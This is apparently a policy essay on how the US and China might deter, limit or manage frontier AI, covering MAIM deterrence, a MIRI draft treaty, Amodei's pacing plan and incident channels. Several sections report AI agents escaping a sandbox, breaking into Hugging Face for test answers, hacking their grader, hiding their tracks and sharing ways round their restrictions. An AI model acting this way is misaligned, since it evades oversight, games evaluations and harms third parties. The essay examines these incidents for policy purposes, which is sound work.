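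MAIM may seem to give leaders more time to react than MAD does. Leaders facing a missile attack have minutes, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks it could take days or weeks. The RAND critics add that a state that reaches superintelligence before being hit could prevent the strike, which gives the leading state a reason to hurry and its rival a reason to strike early.

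The deepest difference is in what survives. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the nuclear case as a formula. A state gains from a first strike only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from nuclear war if it does not, and I is the cost of the attempt. Put I at 1 and D at 100. If the strike has a 90% chance of working, the prize must be worth about 12, but if the chance is 5%, it must be worth 1,920. Missiles that the enemy cannot find therefore keep the peace by making π small. In the same model, a country that loses the race to advanced AI has nothing left to retaliate with, so waiting does not protect it as it protects a nuclear power. That conclusion depends on the assumption that the winner dominates everywhere. A loser that kept its nuclear submarines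 hidden would still have a second-strike capability.

Mazarr concludes that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. MAD depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, while MAIM makes first strikes the policy. In a 2025 commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

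### Would the threat stop anyone?

The best argument in the RAND commentary is that a state threatened with sabotage has an incentive to defy the threat. The state would lose its AI programme by giving in, just as it would in a successful attack, so defiance is the better choice if the attack might fail.

To deter a rival from pursuing an AI project, a state has to threaten something the rival values more than the project. MIRI uses the standard distinction between deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that it will fail, and deterrence by punishment, which persuades it that success won't be worth the consequences. MAIM relies mostly on denial, but sabotage that only delays a project does little to persuade a rival that it will fail, and a state that believes its survival is at stake will tolerate the delay. The threat would therefore have to rest on punishment, such as attacks on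 targets unrelated to AI, which are far more likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even if the rival presses on. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research, and it might choose slower methods if sabotage threatened the riskiest ones most. Ignoring repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions. These benefits are real but smaller than that of deterring the bid altogether. Hendrycks and Khoja still expect deterrence, because they doubt that any state would press on against such a response whatever the consequences.

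The RAND commentary also called the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance deserves that description more than an effort to stop one. Few people would dispute this when the bid is obvious, but a government may have to decide whether to act before it knows whether its rival is making one.

### A suspicion of 60%

Suppose a government's intelligence services think there is a 60% chance that a rival is secretly training a model that would start recursive self-improvement. The figures below are invented and measure harm to that government, on a scale where 100 means falling under the rival's power.

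| | The secret run is real | There is no secret run |
|---|---|---|
| Strike | 30 | 50 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 |

A strike that stops a real project still brings retaliation, a loss of 30. A strike on an innocent country is worse, a loss of 50, because the attacker has started a conflict for nothing and may lose its allies. Failing to stop a real project is a loss of 100. If the government thinks there is a 60% chance that the project is real, its expected loss is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 38 from striking and 0.6 × 100 = 60 from waiting, so it strikes. It would do the same at any probability above 42%, so it would sometimes attack a rival that was probably innocent.

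Modest doubts reverse the decision. If the strike has only an even chance of stopping the run, hitting a real project costs 80 (30 plus half of 100). The average cost of striking rises to 68, so the government should wait. It should also wait if the strike is sure to work but a finished project has only an even chance of giving the rival control, because waiting then costs 30 on average. With either doubt alone, the government should strike only if it is more than 71% sure that the run exists, and with both it should not strike even if it is certain.

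The rival can influence these numbers. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that wants to show it would not use a decisive advantage to violate others' sovereignty, hoping they will not attack before it has one. A convincing signal of restraint would lower the 100 in the table. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out a broader framework of variables that affect the choice to attack.

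The government could also investigate first. Suppose another month of spying would settle the question, but with a 10% chance that a strike would then come too late. The average loss falls to 0.6 × (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 100), or about 22, which is much lower than the loss from striking at once. Striking at once is better only if the chance of being too late exceeds 48%. The government has time to check if a recursion takes months, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but has to act on its 60% estimate if it takes days.

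An innocent rival has a strong reason to cooperate with inspections. If an inspection reduced suspicion to 20%, the loss from waiting would be 20 and the loss from striking 46, so the danger of a strike would pass. This is the strongest argument for MAIM, so Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as a route to cooperation. MIRI considers the reasoning circular, because the threat is supposed to secure inspections, but a government cannot credibly threaten to punish what it cannot detect without them. Suspicion alone may be enough to make the threat credible, but the threat would then apply to innocent and guilty rivals alike.

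### Exposed or protected

RAND's researchers want AI projects to be protected from attack rather than mutually vulnerable. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States watches China closely, keeps up in AI, and hides, disperses and hardens its own data centres. Mazarr assumes that superintelligence would arrive in many small, uneven steps, so that no single moment would justify a war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want an American AI industry that can survive an attack, and they aim neither to win the race nor to slow it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for Washington to commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals model weights or attacks AI infrastructure. The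 detailed plan would be largely secret, and the public version would be deliberately less specific.

Protecting AI projects has its own dangers. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if the projects could withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, a worried rival would have no threat left short of missiles. Mazarr's plan also depends on the United States hiding its own data centres while seeing into China's. If China hid its data centres too, both governments would be left guessing, as in the 60% case, with less chance of finding out.

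MIRI would keep the threat but move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the gathering of large amounts of compute in one place. Other states can see those activities more easily than they can judge what a model can do, and they would have more time to respond. However, everyone would have to wait longer for some of AI's benefits. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar in TIME in 2023, calling for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Under that plan, governments would first agree on limits and then use the threat to enforce them.

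## The case for limiting frontier AI by agreement

Governments could also agree on limits before any of them has a reason to strike. The usual argument starts from loss of control, when people can no longer restrain an AI system that acts in ways they did not intend. A system that could overwhelm a rival's armed forces could also overwhelm those of the country that built it, so even adversaries have a common interest in preventing loss of control.

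In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) explain why they think superintelligence could be catastrophic. Nobody can tell from a model's weights how it will act in a new situation, and developers have not managed to stop their models from lying to users or cheating on tests. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These figures are guesses, but governments would need to find them alarming before they made an agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to stop AI development.

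### Why the case for racing may defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman address readers who care only about national survival. They accept both premises of the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage and that governments know this and act to survive. They argue that if both are true, a race is too dangerous to run.

One danger is that rivals might attack an American project and start a war, and Hendrycks and colleagues also expect such attacks. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways the United States could avoid a serious risk of attack. Its rivals might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something that needs enormous data centres. Or the rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could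 spare time for safety. Spying by rivals doesn't solve the problem either, because a rival that can steal the work keeps pace and one that can't has more reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

If AI could give one state a decisive advantage, loss of control would also be more likely, because such an advantage requires a sudden jump in ability. Control methods that worked on weaker systems might then fail, with little time to invent new ones. Even if the AI stayed under control, the company or officials running the project would have the same overwhelming power over other Americans, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that democracy would survive.

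Advocates of an agreement accept that a government might build superintelligence despite the risk of losing control of it. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance that their own project would escape control, but a 20% chance that China would build superintelligence if they held back. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they will build it. An agreement could change their decision by bringing the 20% below 10%.

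Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but wants to build if the other builds. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. These are the payoffs to one country in their example, with higher numbers better:

| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
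| Build | 2 | 1 |

(Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which would make holding back the best choice even against a rival that builds, and so contradicts their text.)

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and building is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

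The result depends heavily on the score of 0 for a country that holds back while its rival succeeds. Under their own premise, that country would be at its rival's mercy. If that outcome scores −50 instead, a country should hold back only if it is more than 86% sure that its rival will too. If a race that both sides join is nearly as bad, at −40, the threshold falls to 56%. The threshold is *a* / (*a* + *b*), where *a* is how much worse it is to hold back alone than to race together, and *b* is how much better joint restraint is than building alone. Bessent, who thinks nothing would matter if China won, would set *a* very high. An agreement makes more sense to a leader who thinks racing is almost as dangerous as losing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on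 superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman do not think governments could limit AI in general, because armies and hospitals will use much the same systems. They expected a superintelligence project to be easier to single out, since it would need the largest data centres and the economy would not yet depend on it. That distinction looks weaker now than when they wrote in late 2024, because companies use their commercial models to help build the next ones.

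### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Amodei gradually came to support pacing AI development. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that governments treat large models roughly as they treat aircraft. Outside experts would test the models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a release. He thought stricter rules might become necessary, perhaps soon. He also signed an open letter in which employees of leading laboratories asked for the means to pace development. Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to the blogger Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

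In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for going further. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could hijack computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

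His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This is legally difficult in places, so governments would have to help.
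3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible and they can check compliance.

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators immediately and called on governments to require its competitors to do the same. Without evaluators inside the companies, nobody could tell whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down.

Amodei thought calls for a slowdown in 2023 made little sense. Models were then too weak to act on their own or deceive anyone in a sustained way, and he compares studying their safety to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more about what can go wrong from today's models. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities, spent on safety work, could greatly reduce the risk.

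Amodei insists that democracies keep their lead and slow down by no more than the length of that lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes the passage in which he agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger". Amodei expects Chinese projects to take the risks that American companies try to avoid. He thinks that if those risks did not end in disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Anthropic also says that democracies must lead in AI and should not waste their advantage in compute.

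This condition creates a problem for the plan, because Amodei wants a year or two and the experts who spoke to Tuquero put the American lead at a few months. Democracies acting alone could not provide that much time without falling behind, unless China slowed down too. China might slow somewhat. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that pacing in the United States would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. That would lengthen the American lead, though nobody knows by how much.

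The rest of the time would have to come from a deal with Beijing, and Amodei doesn't expect one soon. He hoped that Trump and Xi would agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, but thought a joint "speed limit" on AI progress would be very difficult because of AI's military value. *Silly* (2026), a hostile blog post on A Plebe's Site, reports these remarks and calls it "national suicide" to rely on an enemy's promise not to use AI for weapons.

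### The reception in industry, Washington and Beijing

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the proposal. Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Kumari writes that Altman worries about one person or company gaining too much power as well as about loss of control. The competitors' support matters because none of them wants to slow down alone, but only the promise to admit evaluators committed OpenAI to anything definite.

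Trump said no. His claim that whoever wins AI wins is a good objection to a country slowing down alone by more than its lead, which Amodei doesn't propose. It is a weaker objection to slowing down by no more than that lead, unless every month of lead is valuable in itself. Altman's indirect reply, as Alberto paraphrases it, was that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. Trump has since announced work on joint guardrails with Xi, so his refusal may not be final.

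Beijing's objection is harder to answer. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in cutting-edge technology and to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The first charge is close to Amodei's own position, since he wants the United States to stay ahead and supports chip controls that keep China behind. A Chinese official could share his fear of losing control of AI and still see no reason to sign an agreement that kept China in second place. To interest Beijing, the United States would probably have to offer something else, such as access to chips, but that would shorten the lead Amodei wants to protect.

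The Anthropic CEO's language may not help either. In a 2026 letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a freelance policy adviser thinks it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after calling it "authoritarian" and "militarily existential". The adviser cites a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. But that study was about the public, and leaders who want a deal can ignore an essay by a company executive.

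It isn't clear that China's leaders share the fear. Hanania asks in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?* why a state that readily suppresses anything it thinks harmful has not slowed AI research. One possible answer is that China's leaders see little danger in the specialised AI they say they prefer. If so, the common interest exists, but they haven't recognised it.

### Critics who want less, and critics who want more

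Bauschard agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei never explains how a lead in models becomes military domination. Drones need factories, minerals and trained crews, and a country can lead in models while trailing in all of these. Bauschard also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control when he writes about safety, but assuming that it will obey the Chinese state when he writes about China. Amodei could reply that these are alternative dangers, and he does warn both that China might win and that it might lose control of its AI. The point about factories is stronger, because it suggests that democracies could slow down by more than their lead in models without losing a war.

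Some versions of pacing would benefit the leading companies. Two American firms, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate the frontier, and an agreement among the leaders to limit progress could protect them from newcomers. Alberto reports that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing before Anthropic sells shares to the public. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to avoid new regulators that could concentrate power in a few companies, and they are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its harms. They propose a cautious version in which nobody commits to slowing down yet, but the government defines in advance when automated AI research becomes dangerous. Companies that crossed that threshold would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety and to spreading existing AI. Meanwhile, the government would pay for better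 verification technology and try to extend the lead over China.

Others object that democracies have no right to handle the problem alone, or are unable to. The Toda Peace Institute, a peace research organisation, wants a United Nations process on verifying frontier AI and a body with worldwide legitimacy that could restrict the most dangerous systems. Such a body would answer part of Beijing's complaint, but it could take years to set up, and Amodei's worst fears are for 6 to 12 months from now.

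MIRI's researchers think pacing is much too weak. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that even if the United States and China both stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years, and MIRI's researchers think safety research may need decades. Many people outside MIRI also want a halt of some kind. In late 2025 tens of thousands signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement doesn't specify how a ban would work, which MIRI's draft treaty tries to do.

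### A treaty to halt the most dangerous work

The draft limits the amount of compute that anyone may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Its main limits are these:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
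| Training that uses more than 10²² operations but stays under those limits | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Unrestricted |
| Connecting more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent | Only in declared and monitored sites |

The limit on chips would help enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the chip limit by accident. That many chips would perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone who stayed under the chip limit could therefore train small models without telling anyone but could hardly train a forbidden one.

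Scher and colleagues set the limit low deliberately, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about three times as much compute as their draft agreement would allow, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. The draft would let people keep using those models. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what states already had, forcing the main naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

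Countries would have 120 days to find all their larger groups of chips, move them to declared sites and register them. Intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but a group of under 100 may be hard to find. Inspectors would track new AI chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible because very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Members could not sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty, which would give those countries a reason to join. Checking what registered chips are being used for would be harder.

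The draft's ban on some research is its most contentious part, and Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary because better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. After three years at that rate, a training run at the compute limit would produce a model that once needed about 27 times as much compute. The draft therefore restricts research on better ways to train general models, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal.

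To enforce this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. The leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 researchers, so officials could watch many of them. The closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default. But nuclear weapons also need uranium or plutonium, which governments can control. The draft's commentary acknowledges that a few people working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers might escape notice.

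### Who decides, and who enforces

The United States and China would run the treaty through an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later. A technical body would monitor chips and training. In an emergency, it could change the limits at once, and the change could last up to 30 days without the Council's approval. Any member could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site in another country, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's decision.

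However, the Council can act only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty. The draft gives each the right to gather its own intelligence on the other, which helps to detect cheating, but it provides no impartial judge between the two countries that matter most.

Enforcement would start with sanctions and could escalate to what the draft calls "protective actions", including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A country with credible evidence that another was trying to build superintelligence could act on its own judgement, and the Council would review the action afterwards. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large groups of chips, and accept that others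 might still attack it if it resumed.

This proposal adds agreed limits and inspections to sabotage deterrence. The limits help because they supply the early red line that MIRI found missing from MAIM. The promise not to retaliate is much less convincing. China would have to accept an American strike on a Chinese data centre without responding, based on American evidence, and the Council that reviewed the strike could not condemn it without America's vote. Katzke and Futerman think a treaty would need far less force. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that once leaders understood how dangerous a race was, the prospect of war might be enforcement enough. That would be true of two rational governments that agreed about the danger, but not of one that thought it exaggerated.

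Unlike Amodei's plan, the draft also answers Beijing's complaint, by giving China an equal vote. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among its drawbacks. Washington would find both much harder to accept than Trump found pacing. The draft would also give governments new powers to watch companies and researchers, which an authoritarian state could abuse. Its defence is that superintelligence on the present course would give far more power to perhaps one to ten people.

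Scher and colleagues would begin with modest steps to build confidence and add the limits later. But their draft treaty is already partly out of date. It leaves people free to run existing models, and they warn in the commentary that this approach would no longer be enough once AI could do much of the work of AI research, because inspectors would then have to monitor what people use models for. Amodei thinks that kind of research has begun. A treaty written now would probably need more intrusive inspections than the draft proposes.

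Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the AI security company Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty is a non-starter, because the US Senate would have to ratify it and nobody yet has the technology to verify that China had stopped. They expect Trump and Xi to make a deal only after a disaster, such as an AI-caused blackout that kills two million people, and they want the United States to have the tools to enforce a deal ready by then. MIRI's researchers also want to prepare those tools in advance, but they warn that delay makes a halt harder to enforce, because more chips will be in circulation and models will need less compute to become dangerous.

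## The case for agreed procedures for incidents and disputes

An agreement to limit AI may have to wait for a disaster, as Jeremie and Edouard Harris expect, but governments could decide now how they would deal with each other during one. Supporters of this narrower approach want rivals to set up an incident channel and a way to settle complaints, without having to slow down or trust each other. In Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing says the US and Chinese governments need only acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities.

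Specialists call such arrangements confidence-building measures. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, defines them as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that accidents are less likely to escalate. Lonergan counts the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 as one, because it would neither restrain AI development nor change who is ahead. The channel also has no verification or enforcement. People who fear superintelligence will find this far too little, but these limits help explain how Trump could accept the channel within two weeks of refusing a slowdown.

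Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It would set rules for how drones and crewless ships behave near another country's forces, and give officers a way to ask about odd behaviour, perhaps by hotline. They based it on the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on incidents at sea. Such an agreement would need little inspection, because a navy can see whether a drone keeps to the rules without reading its code.

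Software agents are harder, because an intruder in a computer network doesn't show whose it is. Horowitz and Scharre also warn that confidence-building measures need a shared interest, and that the United States, China and Russia have no clear shared interest in how states behave in cyberspace. More recent proposals try to avoid this problem by covering fewer kinds of incident. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes a channel for malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by criminals or terrorists. Governments would discuss deliberate state attacks elsewhere. There are signs that both governments worry about the incidents the channel would cover. China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, and Anthropic's Mythos model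 alarmed officials in both countries.

Some former American officials give a more self-interested reason for dialogue. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, as calling it "self-preservation" because it shows Washington where Chinese AI is going.

Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts have produced much of the detail of the proposed procedures. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua have run one such dialogue since 2019, and Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes its survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).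 Sisson proposes that only humans be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the term allows the same amount of machine autonomy in both countries. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

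In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The company had been testing how well they could hack, with their usual refusals reduced, in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet. According to Rogoff's *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in other companies' software and broke into Hugging Face because its database held the answers to the test. Nobody noticed for days, and the breach apparently spread to a second firm. One model reportedly left notes on how later systems could get out more easily. Imran Khalid writes in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) that nearly 700 agents took part and covered their tracks.

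Other cases came to light in September. In June, an OpenAI model had entered closed parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Channel 4 News' *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that the company did not discover the intrusion until August and told the Australian government in September. In the spring, OpenAI agents had turned a disused German software wiki into a message board. They posted about 18,000 times, sharing ways to get around their restrictions and notes on using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

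A hostile government would have found the evidence damning, because its investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated agents hiding their tracks and learned that the developer had set them to hack with some safeguards off. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects to calling the models "rogue" because they were doing the task OpenAI gave them. Khlaaf has a point about the cause, but it makes reassuring such a government harder, since an honest explanation would have to begin by admitting that the company had told the models to hack.

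These intrusions affected an American company and friendly countries. Zilan Qian asked Channel 4 News what would happen if an American agent hacked a Chinese website, or the reverse. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no attack was under way. He thinks a hotline could be "a step in the right direction", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

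The two governments would have to arrange this before a crisis, because they would have very little time during one. It took days to notice the Hugging Face intruders and longer to learn whose they were, whereas automated defences respond in seconds. Jiang fears that one country's defensive AI will react to something suspicious, and that the other country will mistake this for an attack and retaliate before anyone understands what happened. If the target were a nuclear command network, leaders might have minutes to decide. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that even current AI could impair leaders' judgement at such a moment, by flooding them with information and amplifying their blind spots.

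### Designing the channel

The public statements about the September channel leave out who will staff it, what counts as an incident and what happens after an alert. These details will largely determine whether the channel is useful.

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a distinct event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. Read strictly, this definition would probably exclude the Medicare intrusion, which endangered nobody. A better test is whether the other government could mistake the event for an attack. Under this test, a quiet intrusion into a power company would count, but a huge fraud by chatbot would not. Theft of model weights should also count, because a thief could use an American model against China. A model's country of origin is already a poor guide to who is using it. In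 November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a suspected Chinese state-linked group had used its Claude model to spy on about 30 organisations.

Companies and universities hold most of the knowledge about frontier models, while governments hold the authority. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls this an "expertise-authority gap". An office that handles incident notices therefore needs both engineers who can judge a technical report and diplomats who can make commitments. For the US side, Elmgren and Koh would pair the State Department with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main point of contact with AI developers. In China they would pair the foreign ministry with the Cyberspace Administration, the lead AI regulator. They prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels tend to disrupt military contacts first.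 Jiang's military hotline has the advantage of involving the soldiers who would carry out any retaliation. Both channels could operate if the civilian office copied every notice to the military one.

A duty to warn works only if the country responsible knows what its AI has done. Hugging Face detected the agents before OpenAI knew they were its own, so the victim also needs a right to ask. A reasonable rule might require the other country to acknowledge the question within an hour and give a first answer within six hours, even if that answer is "we don't know yet". The existing telephone link between the two defence ministries is too slow for this, because setting up a call takes 48 hours' notice. Governments would also have to make companies report to them quickly. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the private sector is missing from the plan.

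A standard form for reporting incidents could ask whose AI system it is, when it started, what task it had, what it has touched, whether it has stopped and how to block it. It would not ask for model weights, or for how a government detected the intruder. Elmgren and Koh would keep blame and intelligence out of the channel, and would have officials exchange ordinary safety information between emergencies so that the people at each end know each other and the forms.

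**Escalating complaints.** Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body with specialist groups under a coordinating group, which would also review incidents afterwards. They model it on the existing US-Chinese forum on military encounters at sea. The body could set a deadline for each stage of a complaint. Experts might get a day to establish the facts, then vice-ministers three days to agree on a remedy, before the matter reached the leaders. Anything that killed people or involved nuclear systems would go to the leaders at once. Deadlines stop officials from delaying a complaint indefinitely and give a leader under pressure a reason to wait.

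These procedures need competent agencies to carry them out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that if no agency can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action, the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process". This may be harder for Washington than for Beijing, because several American agencies share responsibility for AI, while China's foreign ministry handles it in its arms control department.

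### Settling the complaint

Once the immediate danger has passed, the injured country will want an explanation and perhaps compensation. Governments have four main procedures to choose from.

| Procedure | Who takes part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The two governments alone | An agreed account, or none |
| Fact-finding | A panel that both accept | A report on what happened |
| Mediation | A third party that both accept | Proposals that either may refuse |
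| Arbitration | Judges whom the parties choose | A binding decision |

Great powers seldom accept binding decisions on security. In 1985 the United States walked out of a case that Nicaragua had brought against it at the International Court of Justice, and in 2016 China rejected an arbitration ruling on the South China Sea. Both countries accepted binding rulings on trade at the World Trade Organization, but the United States later blocked the appointment of appeal judges until the appeals body stopped working. A dispute body that could rule against either country would probably never be created, or would not survive its first hard case.

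Consultation suits rival governments best, because neither can lose. It also fails most easily, since each can keep repeating its own version of events. Fact-finding is a useful second step. In 1904 Russian warships fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats, and Britain came close to war with Russia. The two governments let a commission of naval officers establish what had happened, and Russia paid compensation. A panel investigating an AI incident could similarly compare the developer's logs with the victim's. The two countries might each name two engineers and jointly choose a fifth from a third country, and the panel would report on causes without assigning guilt.

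Mediation is worth keeping as a fallback if the two governments stop speaking, but it is too slow for the first day of an incident. Arbitration could settle how much money is owed once the two sides agree on the facts. Even the United States and Iran accepted arbitration in 1981, under a deal that Algeria mediated.

### A blackout, hour by hour

Suppose an American company asks an AI agent to find faults in a simulated power network. The agent reaches the internet through a software flaw, enters the control system of a real Chinese provincial grid, and mistakes it for the simulation. Three hours in, it opens switches at two substations, cutting power to 300,000 homes. Chinese engineers see that the commands are coming from rented servers in the United States.

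| Hour | No procedure | Agreed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Chinese security officials meet. Cyber units prepare to respond. | They meet and prepare too, but the Chinese contact point also sends Washington the server addresses and asks, "Is this yours?" |
| 5 | Chinese defensive software attacks the servers and knocks out other customers, including a hospital. | US officials reply that they are investigating. China blocks the servers but holds off from attacking them. |
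| 8 | American leaders hear that China has attacked a US data centre. Chinese leaders hear that America has attacked the grid. | The server company identifies its customer. US officials report that the agent is American, that nobody authorised the intrusion and that the developer will stop it at 8.40. |
| 9 | US cyber units strike back. | Chinese engineers see the commands stop at 8.40. |
| 12 | An American diplomat telephones Beijing. Nobody answers. | American engineers send a list of everything the agent touched, so that China can check for anything it left behind. |
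| 24 | The developer finds out what its agent did. Its admission now sounds like an excuse. | Vice-ministers agree on a joint review and on what to tell the public. |

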